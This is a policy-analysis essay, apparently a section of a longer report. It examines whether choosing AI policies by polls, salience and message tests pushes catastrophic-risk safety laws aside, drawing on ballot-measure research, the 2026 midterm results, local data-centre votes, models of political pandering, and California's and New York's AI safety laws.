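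The right response depends on which explanation is correct. Evidence might persuade someone who doubts the danger, but it would do little for someone who can't bear to think about it. A pollster could try to tell which explanation is right by describing a single danger, such as a virus designed with AI, and randomly varying how many people it would kill, how soon it might happen, and whether the message includes evidence that it could happen. If the evidence made the message much more persuasive and the death toll made little difference, disbelief would be the better explanation.

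### Has concern about losing control fallen?

According to the forum post, the Seismic Foundation surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing partly on the same survey, write that concern is "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls.

The Seismic survey ran only once, in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each country, so it can't show a two-year fall by itself. Any earlier survey it is compared with may have used different wording or covered different countries. Neither the post nor the paper gives the questions behind its percentages, so 67%, 36% and 60% may not measure the same thing.

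Wording could easily account for a gap this large. If a poll asks people whether they are concerned about losing control of AI, everyone can say yes. If it asks them to pick their main worries from a list, some of the people who are concerned about loss of control may pick job losses or scams instead. The same public could therefore be 60% concerned on the first question, with only 36% picking loss of control on the second.

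Pollsters have to repeat the same question to find a trend. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In mid-2025, 43% were. That looks much more like steady concern than a collapse, though the question covers only extinction, which is narrower than loss of control, and the polls cover only one country.

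Even a real fall in concern wouldn't show that warnings about extinction had backfired. People may have become less worried because they started using chatbots and found them helpful, for example. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that such warnings raise concern, at least briefly.

### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks advocates do themselves harm by hiding what they believe. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners will treat the risk of extinction as an embarrassing thing to believe in if the speaker seems embarrassed to raise it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

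Message tests provide little evidence about this, because respondents read text on a screen and have no speaker to take a cue from. But Soares relies mostly on his own experience of such conversations. Trippenbach and colleagues think people in the AI safety community are a poor guide to what persuades the public, because warnings of extinction moved them to act, which is unusual.

Short messages may also be particularly bad at conveying the risk of extinction. People can grasp a higher electricity bill from one sentence, but the claim that AI could kill everybody needs an argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how views changed when people heard the argument at length, at a Harvard University event about Soares' book with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event,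 the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it.

This is weak evidence about the general public. People who choose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone are already unusually worried, as their median estimate of 50% beforehand shows. There was no control group, the second survey came straight after the event, and people who left unconvinced may not have filled it in. Still, the newcomers' estimates changed most, which would be surprising if people generally shut out the subject. The event changed people's estimates much more than their policy priorities. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose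 only from 93% to 96%, though it had little room to rise.

A large trial could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly assign people to a one-sentence warning or a twenty-minute discussion about either extinction or jobs, then ask them a month later to contact their representative. If extinction did much better in the discussion than in the warning, campaigns would have reason to keep it for public meetings and long interviews and use other subjects in their adverts.

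The public's ranking of messages may also be a poor guide to what persuades lawmakers. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has briefed British politicians directly about extinction. With three full-time staff, it persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly, according to the forum post, which praises the campaign. The statement they signed mentions the risk of extinction in its first sentence, so the subject clearly didn't deter all of them. But no comparison group of politicians heard only about jobs or the environment, so we can't tell whether extinction was the best argument.

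The message also has to justify the policy. Soares' institute wants governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Governments could address electricity bills by making AI companies pay for their own power, and job losses by taxing the companies and supporting workers. Neither problem would justify a worldwide halt, so a campaign for a halt has to explain why its supporters think the technology could kill everyone, even if that message scores lowest.

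## Checking the results against elections and ballot measures

Ballot measures are the best check on issue polls because people vote directly on a policy, without a candidate whose personality or party record could affect their choice. They also usually vote after opponents have campaigned against the policy. Policies that most people say they support often get much less support in the actual vote, and some lose.

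### Issue polls and referendum results

Jonathan Robinson, John Sides and Christopher Warshaw compared the results of statewide ballot measures from 1958 to 2020 with estimates of opinion on the same subjects in the same states. Few states have their own polls on any given policy, so the team used a statistical model that estimates how opinion varies between kinds of people and then adjusts for each state's population. Robinson told Grossmann (2022), in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, that this produced about 200 pairs of estimates and results, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. The polls therefore accounted for 36–49% of the variation in results (the square of the correlation), so they were informative but left more than half of the variation unexplained.

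The most popular policies fell furthest short of their polling, whichever side proposed them. Background checks for gun buyers and higher minimum wages, which the left favours, got fewer votes than the polls implied, and so did parental consent for abortion and education changes such as charter schools, which the right favours. Results on evenly divided issues were closer to the polls.

Some of this pattern would appear with any imperfect predictor. Suppose measures average 65% in polls and 55% at the ballot box, with standard deviations of 12 and 10 points, and the two correlate at 0.65. Then:

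expected vote = 55% + 0.65 × (10/12) × (poll − 65%)

A policy that polls at 50% would get about 47% of the vote, one at 65% would get 55%, and one at 85% would get about 66%. The gap grows from 3 points to 19, even though voters in this example have no special dislike of popular policies. A campaign should therefore subtract more from a very high poll number than from a middling one.

Individual cases vary a lot:

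| Measure | Support in polls | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gun background checks, Nevada, 2016 | 86% (modelled) | 50.4% |
| Gun background checks, Maine, 2016 | 83% (modelled) | 48% |
| Graduated income tax, Illinois, 2020 | About 67% in spring, 55% in autumn | 45% |
| Abortion rights, Ohio, 2023 | 58% a month before | 57% |

The Maine figure of 83% comes from a New York Times analysis by Nate Cohn, which NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes. Cohn noted that supporters of the background-check measures outspent the gun lobby, so money doesn't explain the defeat. The electorate wasn't especially conservative either. Hillary Clinton carried both Maine and Nevada on the same day, as a New York Times essay quoted in Bearing Arms' *Don't Be So Quick to Believe Single-Issue Polls* (2025) pointed out.

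The campaign itself probably caused much of the loss in support. Pollsters ask whether every gun buyer should have a background check, which sounds like common sense, but opponents in Maine could talk about a hunter lending a rifle to a friend. Party loyalty also seems to have mattered. According to Robinson, Cohn found that votes on the gun measure followed the presidential vote across Maine more closely than votes for Congress did. The policy had appealed to nearly everyone in surveys, but in the election Democrats tended to vote for it and Republicans against it.

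Cohn's critics thought he had exaggerated the importance of this. A reply in The Hill pointed out that background checks won in three of the four states he discussed, and FAIR, a media watchdog, said that the gun measures did not do worse than Clinton. Both points are fair if the question is whether a policy can pass. But a policy with more than 80% support in polls should do much better than a Democratic presidential candidate, and in Maine background checks did only about as well as Clinton.

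Robinson suspects that voters are reluctant to change the law, a tendency political scientists call status quo bias. His team tested this by giving random groups a standard issue question, a version stressing that the policy would change current law, or the official ballot language. Stressing the change tended to reduce support, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favour. But *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments* (2023), a set of slides on the work, concludes that the bias explains only some of the gap and doesn't always shift support in the expected direction. Pollsters studying AI policy could still copy the method cheaply by telling a random half of respondents what the law is now and how the bill would change it.

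The Fulcrum disagrees, arguing that ballot results over the past decade have consistently matched the polls, and cites the Ohio abortion vote. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Ohio pollsters asked about the actual measure a month before the vote, when people had already heard both campaigns. Most AI polls are more like the background-check surveys, because pollsters ask about an idea before anyone has spent money attacking it.

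Even a late poll can be wrong, as one was before Illinois voted on a graduated income tax. Supporters had about $60 million to spend and promised that only the wealthiest residents would pay more. City Journal, a conservative magazine, reports that opponents defeated the measure by warning that the tax would eventually spread to everybody else. A tax on the companies that profit most from AI, which won Blue Rose Research's funding question, would face the same kind of attack. A pollster could measure in an afternoon how much support it loses when respondents read that the companies will pass the cost on to customers.

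Ballot results aren't a perfect record of what the public thinks either. HeraldNet's *Ballot measures can mislead in judging voters' minds* notes that one side often outspends the other by margins almost never seen in candidate races. The Arkansas Poll has compared its results with 45 statewide elections and got six wrong. It finds that misses are more likely on low-profile items and when a campaign departs from the details in the ballot title. A poll on a technical AI measure would risk missing for both reasons.

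### The argument over popularism

Candidates have more freedom than the sponsors of a ballot measure, because they can choose which of their policies to talk about. David Shor, the best-known popularist, thinks they choose badly when they trust their instincts. Democratic campaign staff are mostly young, highly educated and very liberal, unlike the typical voter. He therefore thinks a party must constantly test its ideas to find out which ones appeal to people who differ from its staff.

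*Deciding to Win*, a 2025 report from the centrist Democratic group Welcome, applies this to the party's whole platform. It argues that voters came to see Democrats as preoccupied with issues other than the cost of living. It recommends that the party put popular economic policies first and moderate its positions where they are unpopular, such as on immigration and crime.

Critics call this way of doing politics "Pollingism". One of their complaints is that tests show a message to isolated individuals and don't measure whether people will pass it on. Anat Shenker-Osorio, who advises progressive groups on language, has long argued that a message does little if supporters won't repeat it. A message that bores supporters and mildly pleases everyone else can win a test and then fail to spread.

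If each person who hears a message leads *r* other people to hear it, and they do the same, one paid viewing reaches 1/(1 − *r*) people in total. Suppose message A gains 2 points among those who hear it and has an *r* of 0.1, while message B gains 1.5 points and has an *r* of 0.5:

A: 2 × 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 2.2

B: 1.5 × 1/(1 − 0.5) = 3

Although B lost the test, it has a larger total effect per paid viewing. The arithmetic assumes that friends find a message as persuasive as the original viewers did, which favors B, since people mostly talk about politics with people who already agree with them. Still, the result is a reason to measure how often people share a message rather than trust a strategist's sense of what will catch on, because professionals predicted persuasion badly in the study by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues.

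The other complaint is that choosing positions by polling treats opinion as fixed, when leaders and movements can change it. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021, and it would not have risen if everybody had waited for the polls to shift before arguing for it. Popularists can answer that Barack Obama did wait. He opposed same-sex marriage when he ran in 2008 and endorsed it in 2012, when about half the public was in favour. By then activists, who didn't have to win elections in swing states, had done most of the persuading.

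The critics have a better case on AI than on most subjects, because public opinion about AI is new and changes quickly. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, remarks that two years before the midterms, "Data Center Darline" might not have been such a bad nickname for a politician. By autumn 2026, a Senate candidate in South Carolina was using it as an insult. A message test from 2024 would have been little help in predicting that change.

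### How much a candidate's positions matter

Political scientists have mostly studied whether moderate candidates do better, which is a rough guide to whether popular positions win votes. In a 2015 study, Andrew Hall compared House races from 1980 to 2010 in which a more extreme candidate had narrowly won or narrowly lost the primary. Luck largely decides very close primaries, so the two groups of districts should otherwise be similar. Nominating the more extreme candidate lowered the party's vote share in the general election by about 9 to 13 percentage points.

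A 2018 study by Hall and Daniel Thompson suggests why. Extreme nominees brought out the other party's supporters more than their own, which counts against the idea that a bold platform wins by exciting the base. But both studies infer how extreme a candidate is from who donates to them, so they can't show which positions hurt the candidates.

Moderates' advantage may also have faded. Stephen Utych found in 2020 that moderates used to win congressional elections more often than ideologues, but that the two had recently become about equally likely to win. One would expect this as more people vote for a party regardless of its candidate.

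A single policy can affect an election if it is famous enough. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that House Democrats who had voted for President Obama's health care law did significantly worse in the 2010 midterms, mainly because voters came to see them as more liberal. But that law had dominated the news for a year. Few AI proposals have had nearly as much exposure, so their effect on a candidate's vote share is probably small and hard to detect.

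### Alex Bores and Tom Steyer

Two Democrats with prominent AI policies lost primaries in June 2026. One was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for the House in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state safety law for developers of advanced AI, and proposed an "AI dividend" that would pay the public a share of the wealth AI creates. With 85% of the vote counted, he trailed Micah Lasher 35% to 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

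The race drew more AI money than any other. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has backing from the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. (Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.)

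The result was not necessarily a defeat for AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes. He also had the advantage of being the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler's chosen successor, and City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) lists the West Side of Manhattan and former mayor Michael Bloomberg among the night's winners. With two supporters of AI safety and a Kennedy in the field, the result doesn't show how the dividend alone affected the vote.

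Tom Steyer, a billionaire, ran for governor of California promising guaranteed jobs for workers displaced by AI. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to November. In a late count reported in Critical Report's *Republican Steve Hilton and Democrat Xavier Becerra Lead Race for California Governor* (2026), Becerra had 28.0%, Hilton 24.8% and Steyer 22.6%. Steyer had spent more than $200 million of his own money, according to Fox News, or about $100 per vote.

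Steyer's wealth was easy to attack because he was running as a populist, and LAist (2026) adds that Democrats afraid of being shut out of the general election rallied to whoever was polling best. The voting system also mattered. If about 200,000 of Hilton's voters had picked the other leading Republican, Steyer would have advanced with the same policies and the same number of votes, and commentators might have credited the job guarantee.

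Steyer's promise matched the winning option in Blue Rose Research's March survey, and Bores's dividend resembled the cash payments that came a distant second. These similarities are not reliable evidence about the survey, and they don't show that polling produced either proposal. Bernie Sanders and Cory Booker were both promoting job guarantees in 2018, long before anybody tested one as a response to AI. Showing that a survey led to a campaign promise would require internal memos, drafts from before and after the survey, or testimony from the people who made the decision.

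### What the AI committees bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, by the count Sataua cites. Most of it went to primaries. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan.

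Much of the advertising had nothing to do with AI. NBC News reported that the committees' first adverts, for primaries in Texas and North Carolina, concentrated on immigration and other contentious issues. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported the same about an advert supporting a Republican House candidate in Texas. By August, Tech Oversight had collected over 175 of the committees' adverts, and the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that most of them did not discuss AI as a campaign issue.

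Presumably the committees thought other subjects would win more votes, which fits AI's low ranking in surveys of voters' priorities. Because the adverts were about those other subjects, these races were poor tests of any message about AI. If a candidate wins after a million dollars of adverts about immigration, they may vote in Congress as the AI industry hopes, but voters haven't endorsed the industry's policies.

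Four of the competitive November races that drew AI money went like this:

| Race | AI committee money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from industry-friendly groups | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th District | $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $0.9 million for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
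| Nebraska, Senate | $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

According to Stan, Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But its candidate in Florida lost to a Democrat the industry had backed. Democrats won three of the four races in the table, in a year when they also won control of Congress and gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. Republicans who had AI money behind them lost for many of the same reasons as other Republicans.

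Overall win rates are even less useful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI committees modelled themselves on, could advertise a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half its money went to candidates who lost.

Analysts were more confident about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' anger over them with helping Democrats win. The best example is Ohio, where Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Brown won, but he had also held Ohio's other Senate seat until 2024, was running in a good year for Democrats, and faced an opponent hurt by an unpopular war and high prices. Data centres may well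 have helped him, but only 1% of voters told Cygnal that AI drove their vote, so it is hard to believe that data centres decided many races.

No analyst could settle this by counting winners. Suppose that proposing a popular AI policy adds half a point to a candidate's vote share, and that results in otherwise similar races vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Comparing *n* candidates who proposed it with *n* who didn't gives:

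standard error = 5 × √(2/*n*)

With ten candidates in each group, the standard error is about 2.2 points, more than four times the effect. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take 800 candidates in each group, but the House has only 435 seats. Surveying the same voters before and after a campaign would help, and so would randomising which areas see an advert, as Rick Perry's campaign did.

### Local votes on data centres

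The clearest AI-related results of the year came from towns and counties. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on 3 November, 40 of which were decided in favour of limits. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

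The six votes earlier in the year had gone the same way. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted roughly two to one to restrict future projects (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, banned data centres with 88% of the vote (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

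These results are strong evidence that the opposition in opinion polls is real, at least where people have a project to object to, but weaker evidence about national opinion. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and four of those were rezoning questions in a single town, Wilmington. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where a proposed project has already angered people. Nine of the 41 were non-binding, so voters could register a protest without giving anything up.

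Many of these campaigns were probably one-sided too. The Monterey Park ban had no formal opposition, according to *voters in Monterey Park ban data centers* (2026), because the developer had withdrawn in March and stayed out of the campaign. But companies whose allies raised $100 million for the midterms would probably oppose a statewide measure requiring safety tests for AI models.

Status quo bias probably also helped the opponents of data centres, although it usually hurts people proposing a new law. A ban changes the rules but keeps the neighbourhood as it is, so a voter who is unsure can choose it as the cautious option. With a safety-testing law, the same voter would have to approve new rules, and perhaps a new agency, to prevent something that hasn't happened. Anyone planning such a measure would learn more from Maine's vote on background checks than from Monterey Park's on data centres.

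## Whether the method drops measures against catastrophe

Voters can punish a politician for a bad AI policy only if they notice the harm before the next election, and they may not notice a missing safety test for years. Economists and political scientists have studied when this delay gives politicians a reason to choose a popular policy they believe is wrong.

### When it pays to pander

*Pandering*, as Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts defined it in 2001, means carrying out a policy that voters think is best for them while knowing that another would be better. Snyder (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, retells their example of Earl Warren, who faced a difficult re-election as governor of California in 1950 against an opponent who warned of Communist infiltration. Seven months after denouncing a loyalty oath for university staff, Warren proposed a similar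 one that would make all state employees swear that they were not Communists. His later writings show that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. But polls showed that the public was frightened and wanted anti-Communist laws.

In the three researchers' model, voters want a competent leader but can't see the information a leader acts on. If they don't learn before the election how a policy turned out, they can only judge it by what they already believed, so an unpopular choice looks like incompetence. Leaders in close races have the most reason to pander, since those far ahead can make an unpopular decision and still expect to win, and those far behind have little to lose by making one.

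Canes-Wrone and Shotts later found some support for this in 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. Presidents whose approval was well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*.

The model predicts pandering only in some cases. If voters will probably learn the outcome before they vote, an unpopular but correct decision can win votes. A leader may even gain by doing something both unpopular and harmful, in the hope that voters will assume the leader knows something they don't.

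In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole asked whether voters, an elected official or an unelected official should make a decision. Suppose the popular option is right 60% of the time, and 70% of officials want what is best for voters. Over two decisions, the voters would get 1.2 right on average and an unelected official 1.4. An elected official who badly wants to stay in office would pander before the election and follow their own judgement after it, getting 1.3 right. If the popular option were right 80% of the time, the voters would do best and the pandering official would again come second.

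This assumes that voters learn nothing about the earlier decision before they vote. Maskin and Tirole find that when voters are very likely to learn whether the decision was right, officials choose correctly, including those who don't share the voters' aims.

Officials who expect to pander also have little reason to find out which policy is best, so Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials should make highly technical decisions. Officials who pander do have a reason to pay for polls, which in the model is a waste of money. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that their model probably exaggerates the case against elections, because it assumes that knowing what the public believes doesn't help anyone find the right policy. That assumption is too pessimistic for electricity bills, since people know what they can afford, but it is more reasonable for whether an AI model could help someone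 design a virus.

A simplified version shows how much depends on voters finding out in time. Suppose the popular choice raises an official's chance of re-election by *d*. If it visibly fails before the vote, which has probability *t*, it lowers that chance by *e* instead. The official values another term at *R* and the better policy at *V*. Pandering pays when:

*R*[(1 − *t*)*d* − *te*] > *V*

If the popular choice normally gains 4 points (*d* = 0.04) and a visible failure costs 30 (*e* = 0.30), then:

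| Chance of visible failure before the vote | Net effect on the chance of re-election |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 30 = +2.3 points |
| 50% | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 30 = −13 points |

With a 50% chance of visible failure, even an official who cares only about re-election avoids the popular choice. With a 5% chance, the official panders if they value another term more than about 43 times as much as the better policy. The official no longer gains from the popular choice once the chance of visible failure reaches about 12%.

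Rare catastrophes are like the 5% case. If the chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack is 1% a year, it is about 4% over a four-year term. The official's chance of being blamed for dropping a safety law is lower still, because voters would also have to connect the attack to that law.

Making the catastrophe worse barely changes this, because the most an official can lose is the election. Suppose the attack has a 2% chance of happening and being blamed on the official before the vote, which would make defeat certain. The popular choice still raises the chance of re-election by 1.9 points (0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 100), whether the attack would kill a thousand people or a million.

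The official's conscience could outweigh this. Maskin and Tirole expect less pandering on very important decisions because officials want a legacy, and an official who takes the danger seriously would put a high value on preventing it. But preventing an attack doesn't give an official much of a legacy. In a later model by Scott Ashworth and Shotts, which Snyder also describes, voters re-elect an official who made a popular choice unless events prove it wrong, but re-elect one who made an unpopular choice only if events prove it right. When a safety law works, there may be nothing to prove that it was needed.

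A legislator who has seen worrying evidence may not even share it. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* extends the theory to legislatures, where politicians sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they know so that colleagues will adopt a popular policy.

These models all cover cases where the popular choice is wrong, but most polls find majority support for AI safety rules. A politician who ignores such a rule probably has time and money for only a few policies and picks ones that voters care about more, rather than giving in to voters who oppose the rule. In that case, the *d* in the formula is the electoral advantage of, say, a bill on children's chatbots over a safety law. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect politicians to neglect AI safety than to oppose it.

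### Whether voters reward prevention

Natural disasters provide better evidence than theory does. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

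Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. By their estimates, a president with $27 million could gain about 1,000 votes by spending it on relief, or prevent roughly $400 million of damage by spending it on preparedness, which would gain no votes. The $15 is an average for past projects, so the next project might achieve less. Still, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

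Their tests gave little support to impatience as the reason voters don't reward preparedness. Voters failed to reward it even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, and the largest projects did no better. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went to individuals, but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for AI safety laws, which protect everybody a little and pay nobody directly, whereas a job guarantee or a lower electricity bill benefits identifiable people.

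In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters don't want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, and 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would do the reverse. When asked to write down their thoughts about disaster spending, 30% mentioned prevention without prompting and 33% mentioned relief.

They then described imaginary governors running for re-election. When a governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, the share of respondents who would definitely vote for that governor was 9.9 points higher than when the governor had not increased prevention spending. For relief spending, the difference was 1.5 points.

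Real referendums are weaker evidence that voters support disaster prevention. Voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. With one fewer approval, the rate for prevention would have been slightly below average. Covid may also have raised support in the 2021 survey. By 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen somewhat, although people still put prevention before relief.

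Both studies could be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, while real voters may never hear about a flood wall that works. The researchers suggest that this lack of information explains why preparedness wins no votes. If so, a politician could gain by publicising preparedness work. But survey respondents have only a few facts to consider, while voters in a real campaign also hear about prices, wars and scandals.

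Politicians may also underestimate the demand for prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. An issue poll would correct that mistake, so polling can help prevention if politicians look at how much support it has, but may give them a reason to drop prevention if they look at what wins votes.

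### One safety law under three filters

Suppose a campaign tests five AI policies and gets these invented results. The safety law would require developers of the most advanced models to test them for dangerous abilities and report serious accidents.

| Policy | Support | Among voters' top issues | Votes gained in a message test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety law for advanced models | 78% | 3% | 0.2 points |
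| Protections for children using chatbots | 74% | 12% | 0.9 points |
| Data centres pay for their own power | 70% | 24% | 1.3 points |
| Job guarantee for workers replaced by AI | 58% | 17% | 1.6 points |
| Pause on new data centres | 55% | 20% | 0.7 points |

The safety law has the most support but ranks last on both salience and votes. If the campaign has room for three policies, it would put the law first if it chose by support, but drop it if it chose by salience or votes. Averaging the three ranks would also drop the law, because it would tie for last place with the pause on data centres.

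The campaign could defend any of these choices as following the data. The votes column is the least reliable, because a message test with a standard error of 2 points can't distinguish a gain of 0.2 from one of 1.6. A campaign that ranked policies by votes might therefore drop the safety law largely by chance. The gap in salience is too large to dismiss as chance.

None of the columns shows what the law would achieve. If the law halved a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, it would save 50 lives a year on average. If the attack would kill a million, the law would save an average of 5,000 lives a year, but its scores could be the same.

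Two real polls from May 2026 partly match this pattern. The Tech Oversight Project surveyed the districts of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, about their bill to block state laws on the development of AI models. It asked separately about laws on catastrophic risk and laws on chatbots:

| | Oppose weakening the laws | Less likely to back a candidate who would weaken them |
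|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, California district | 56% | 43% |
| Chatbots, California district | 58% | 53% |
| Catastrophic risk, Massachusetts district | 63% | 58% |
| Chatbots, Massachusetts district | 71% | 66% |

In the California district, catastrophic risk was nearly tied with the other subject on opposition but 10 points behind on votes. In the Massachusetts district, it was 8 points behind on both measures.

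The word "weaken" probably inflated all these figures, and people are poor at predicting their own votes. But both problems affect the two subjects about equally, so comparing them is more useful than any single figure. Even the lowest figure, 43%, would worry most members of Congress if they believed it.

### What legislatures have done

If poll-based selection favours visible harms, legislatures should produce more laws about those harms than about catastrophes. Andrew Hall used AI coding agents to collect the AI bills that state legislators proposed or passed over three years. He reports in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that the bills concentrate on specific near-term issues, especially child safety and schools.

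This fits the theory but is weak evidence that polls are responsible. Chatbots have already harmed children, so a legislator who never looked at a poll might also start with protecting them. Each state also has to write rules for its own schools, while only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a law in one large state can cover most of them. Ten school bills and one safety law could therefore be a sensible division of effort.

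The bills on work are harder to explain by polling. Most of them limit how employers use AI to monitor staff or to hire and fire people. Hall found no state or federal bill that took drastic action against the mass unemployment some AI companies predict. If legislators copied what polls well, they would probably have proposed at least a few job guarantees. This may be partly because bills lag behind polls, and Blue Rose Research published its main survey on the subject only two months before Hall wrote.

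Support for catastrophic-risk measures has also remained high since the fight over SB 1047. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The Gallup question is less relevant because some respondents may have been thinking about their personal data.

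Measures against catastrophe have also become law. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, follow them, and report serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers.

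New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The agreed version requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

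So poll-based selection has not kept catastrophic risk off the agenda, at least in two large states, but both laws lost some of their strongest provisions. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030 to check whether companies were keeping their safety promises. Legislators removed the audits shortly before the final votes, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Without audits, the state depends heavily on whistleblowers to find out when a company breaks its own rules.

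### Polls, lobbying and legislators' own views

Polling can't easily explain the loss of those provisions, because every part of SB 1047 that the AI Policy Institute tested had majority support. Newsom vetoed the bill despite its support, which is hard to explain as pandering.

Lobbying explains more of Governor Newsom's position. Transformer cites a report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats over the previous year. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said the governor took his position because he "needs money from the tech industry."

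Expert advice and legislators' own beliefs also influenced the result. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, who hardly discussed making companies legally liable for harm. This may help explain why SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's liability rules. But the experts also supported "trust but verify", so their advice doesn't explain why legislators later removed the audits. The removal came after months of lobbying, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that industry pressure played a part.

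Polls may still have helped the lobbyists indirectly. Because polls show that AI is a low priority for voters, legislators who want to give way to the industry can conclude that it is politically safe to remove even a popular audit requirement.

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, gave SB 53 a roughly 75% chance of becoming law. He didn't think voters were asking for it, and doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more, but he added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". If Ball was right about the voters, SB 53 passed mainly because its author, outside advocates and the governor's experts wanted something like it, and a party that chose its whole platform by salience would probably not have written it.

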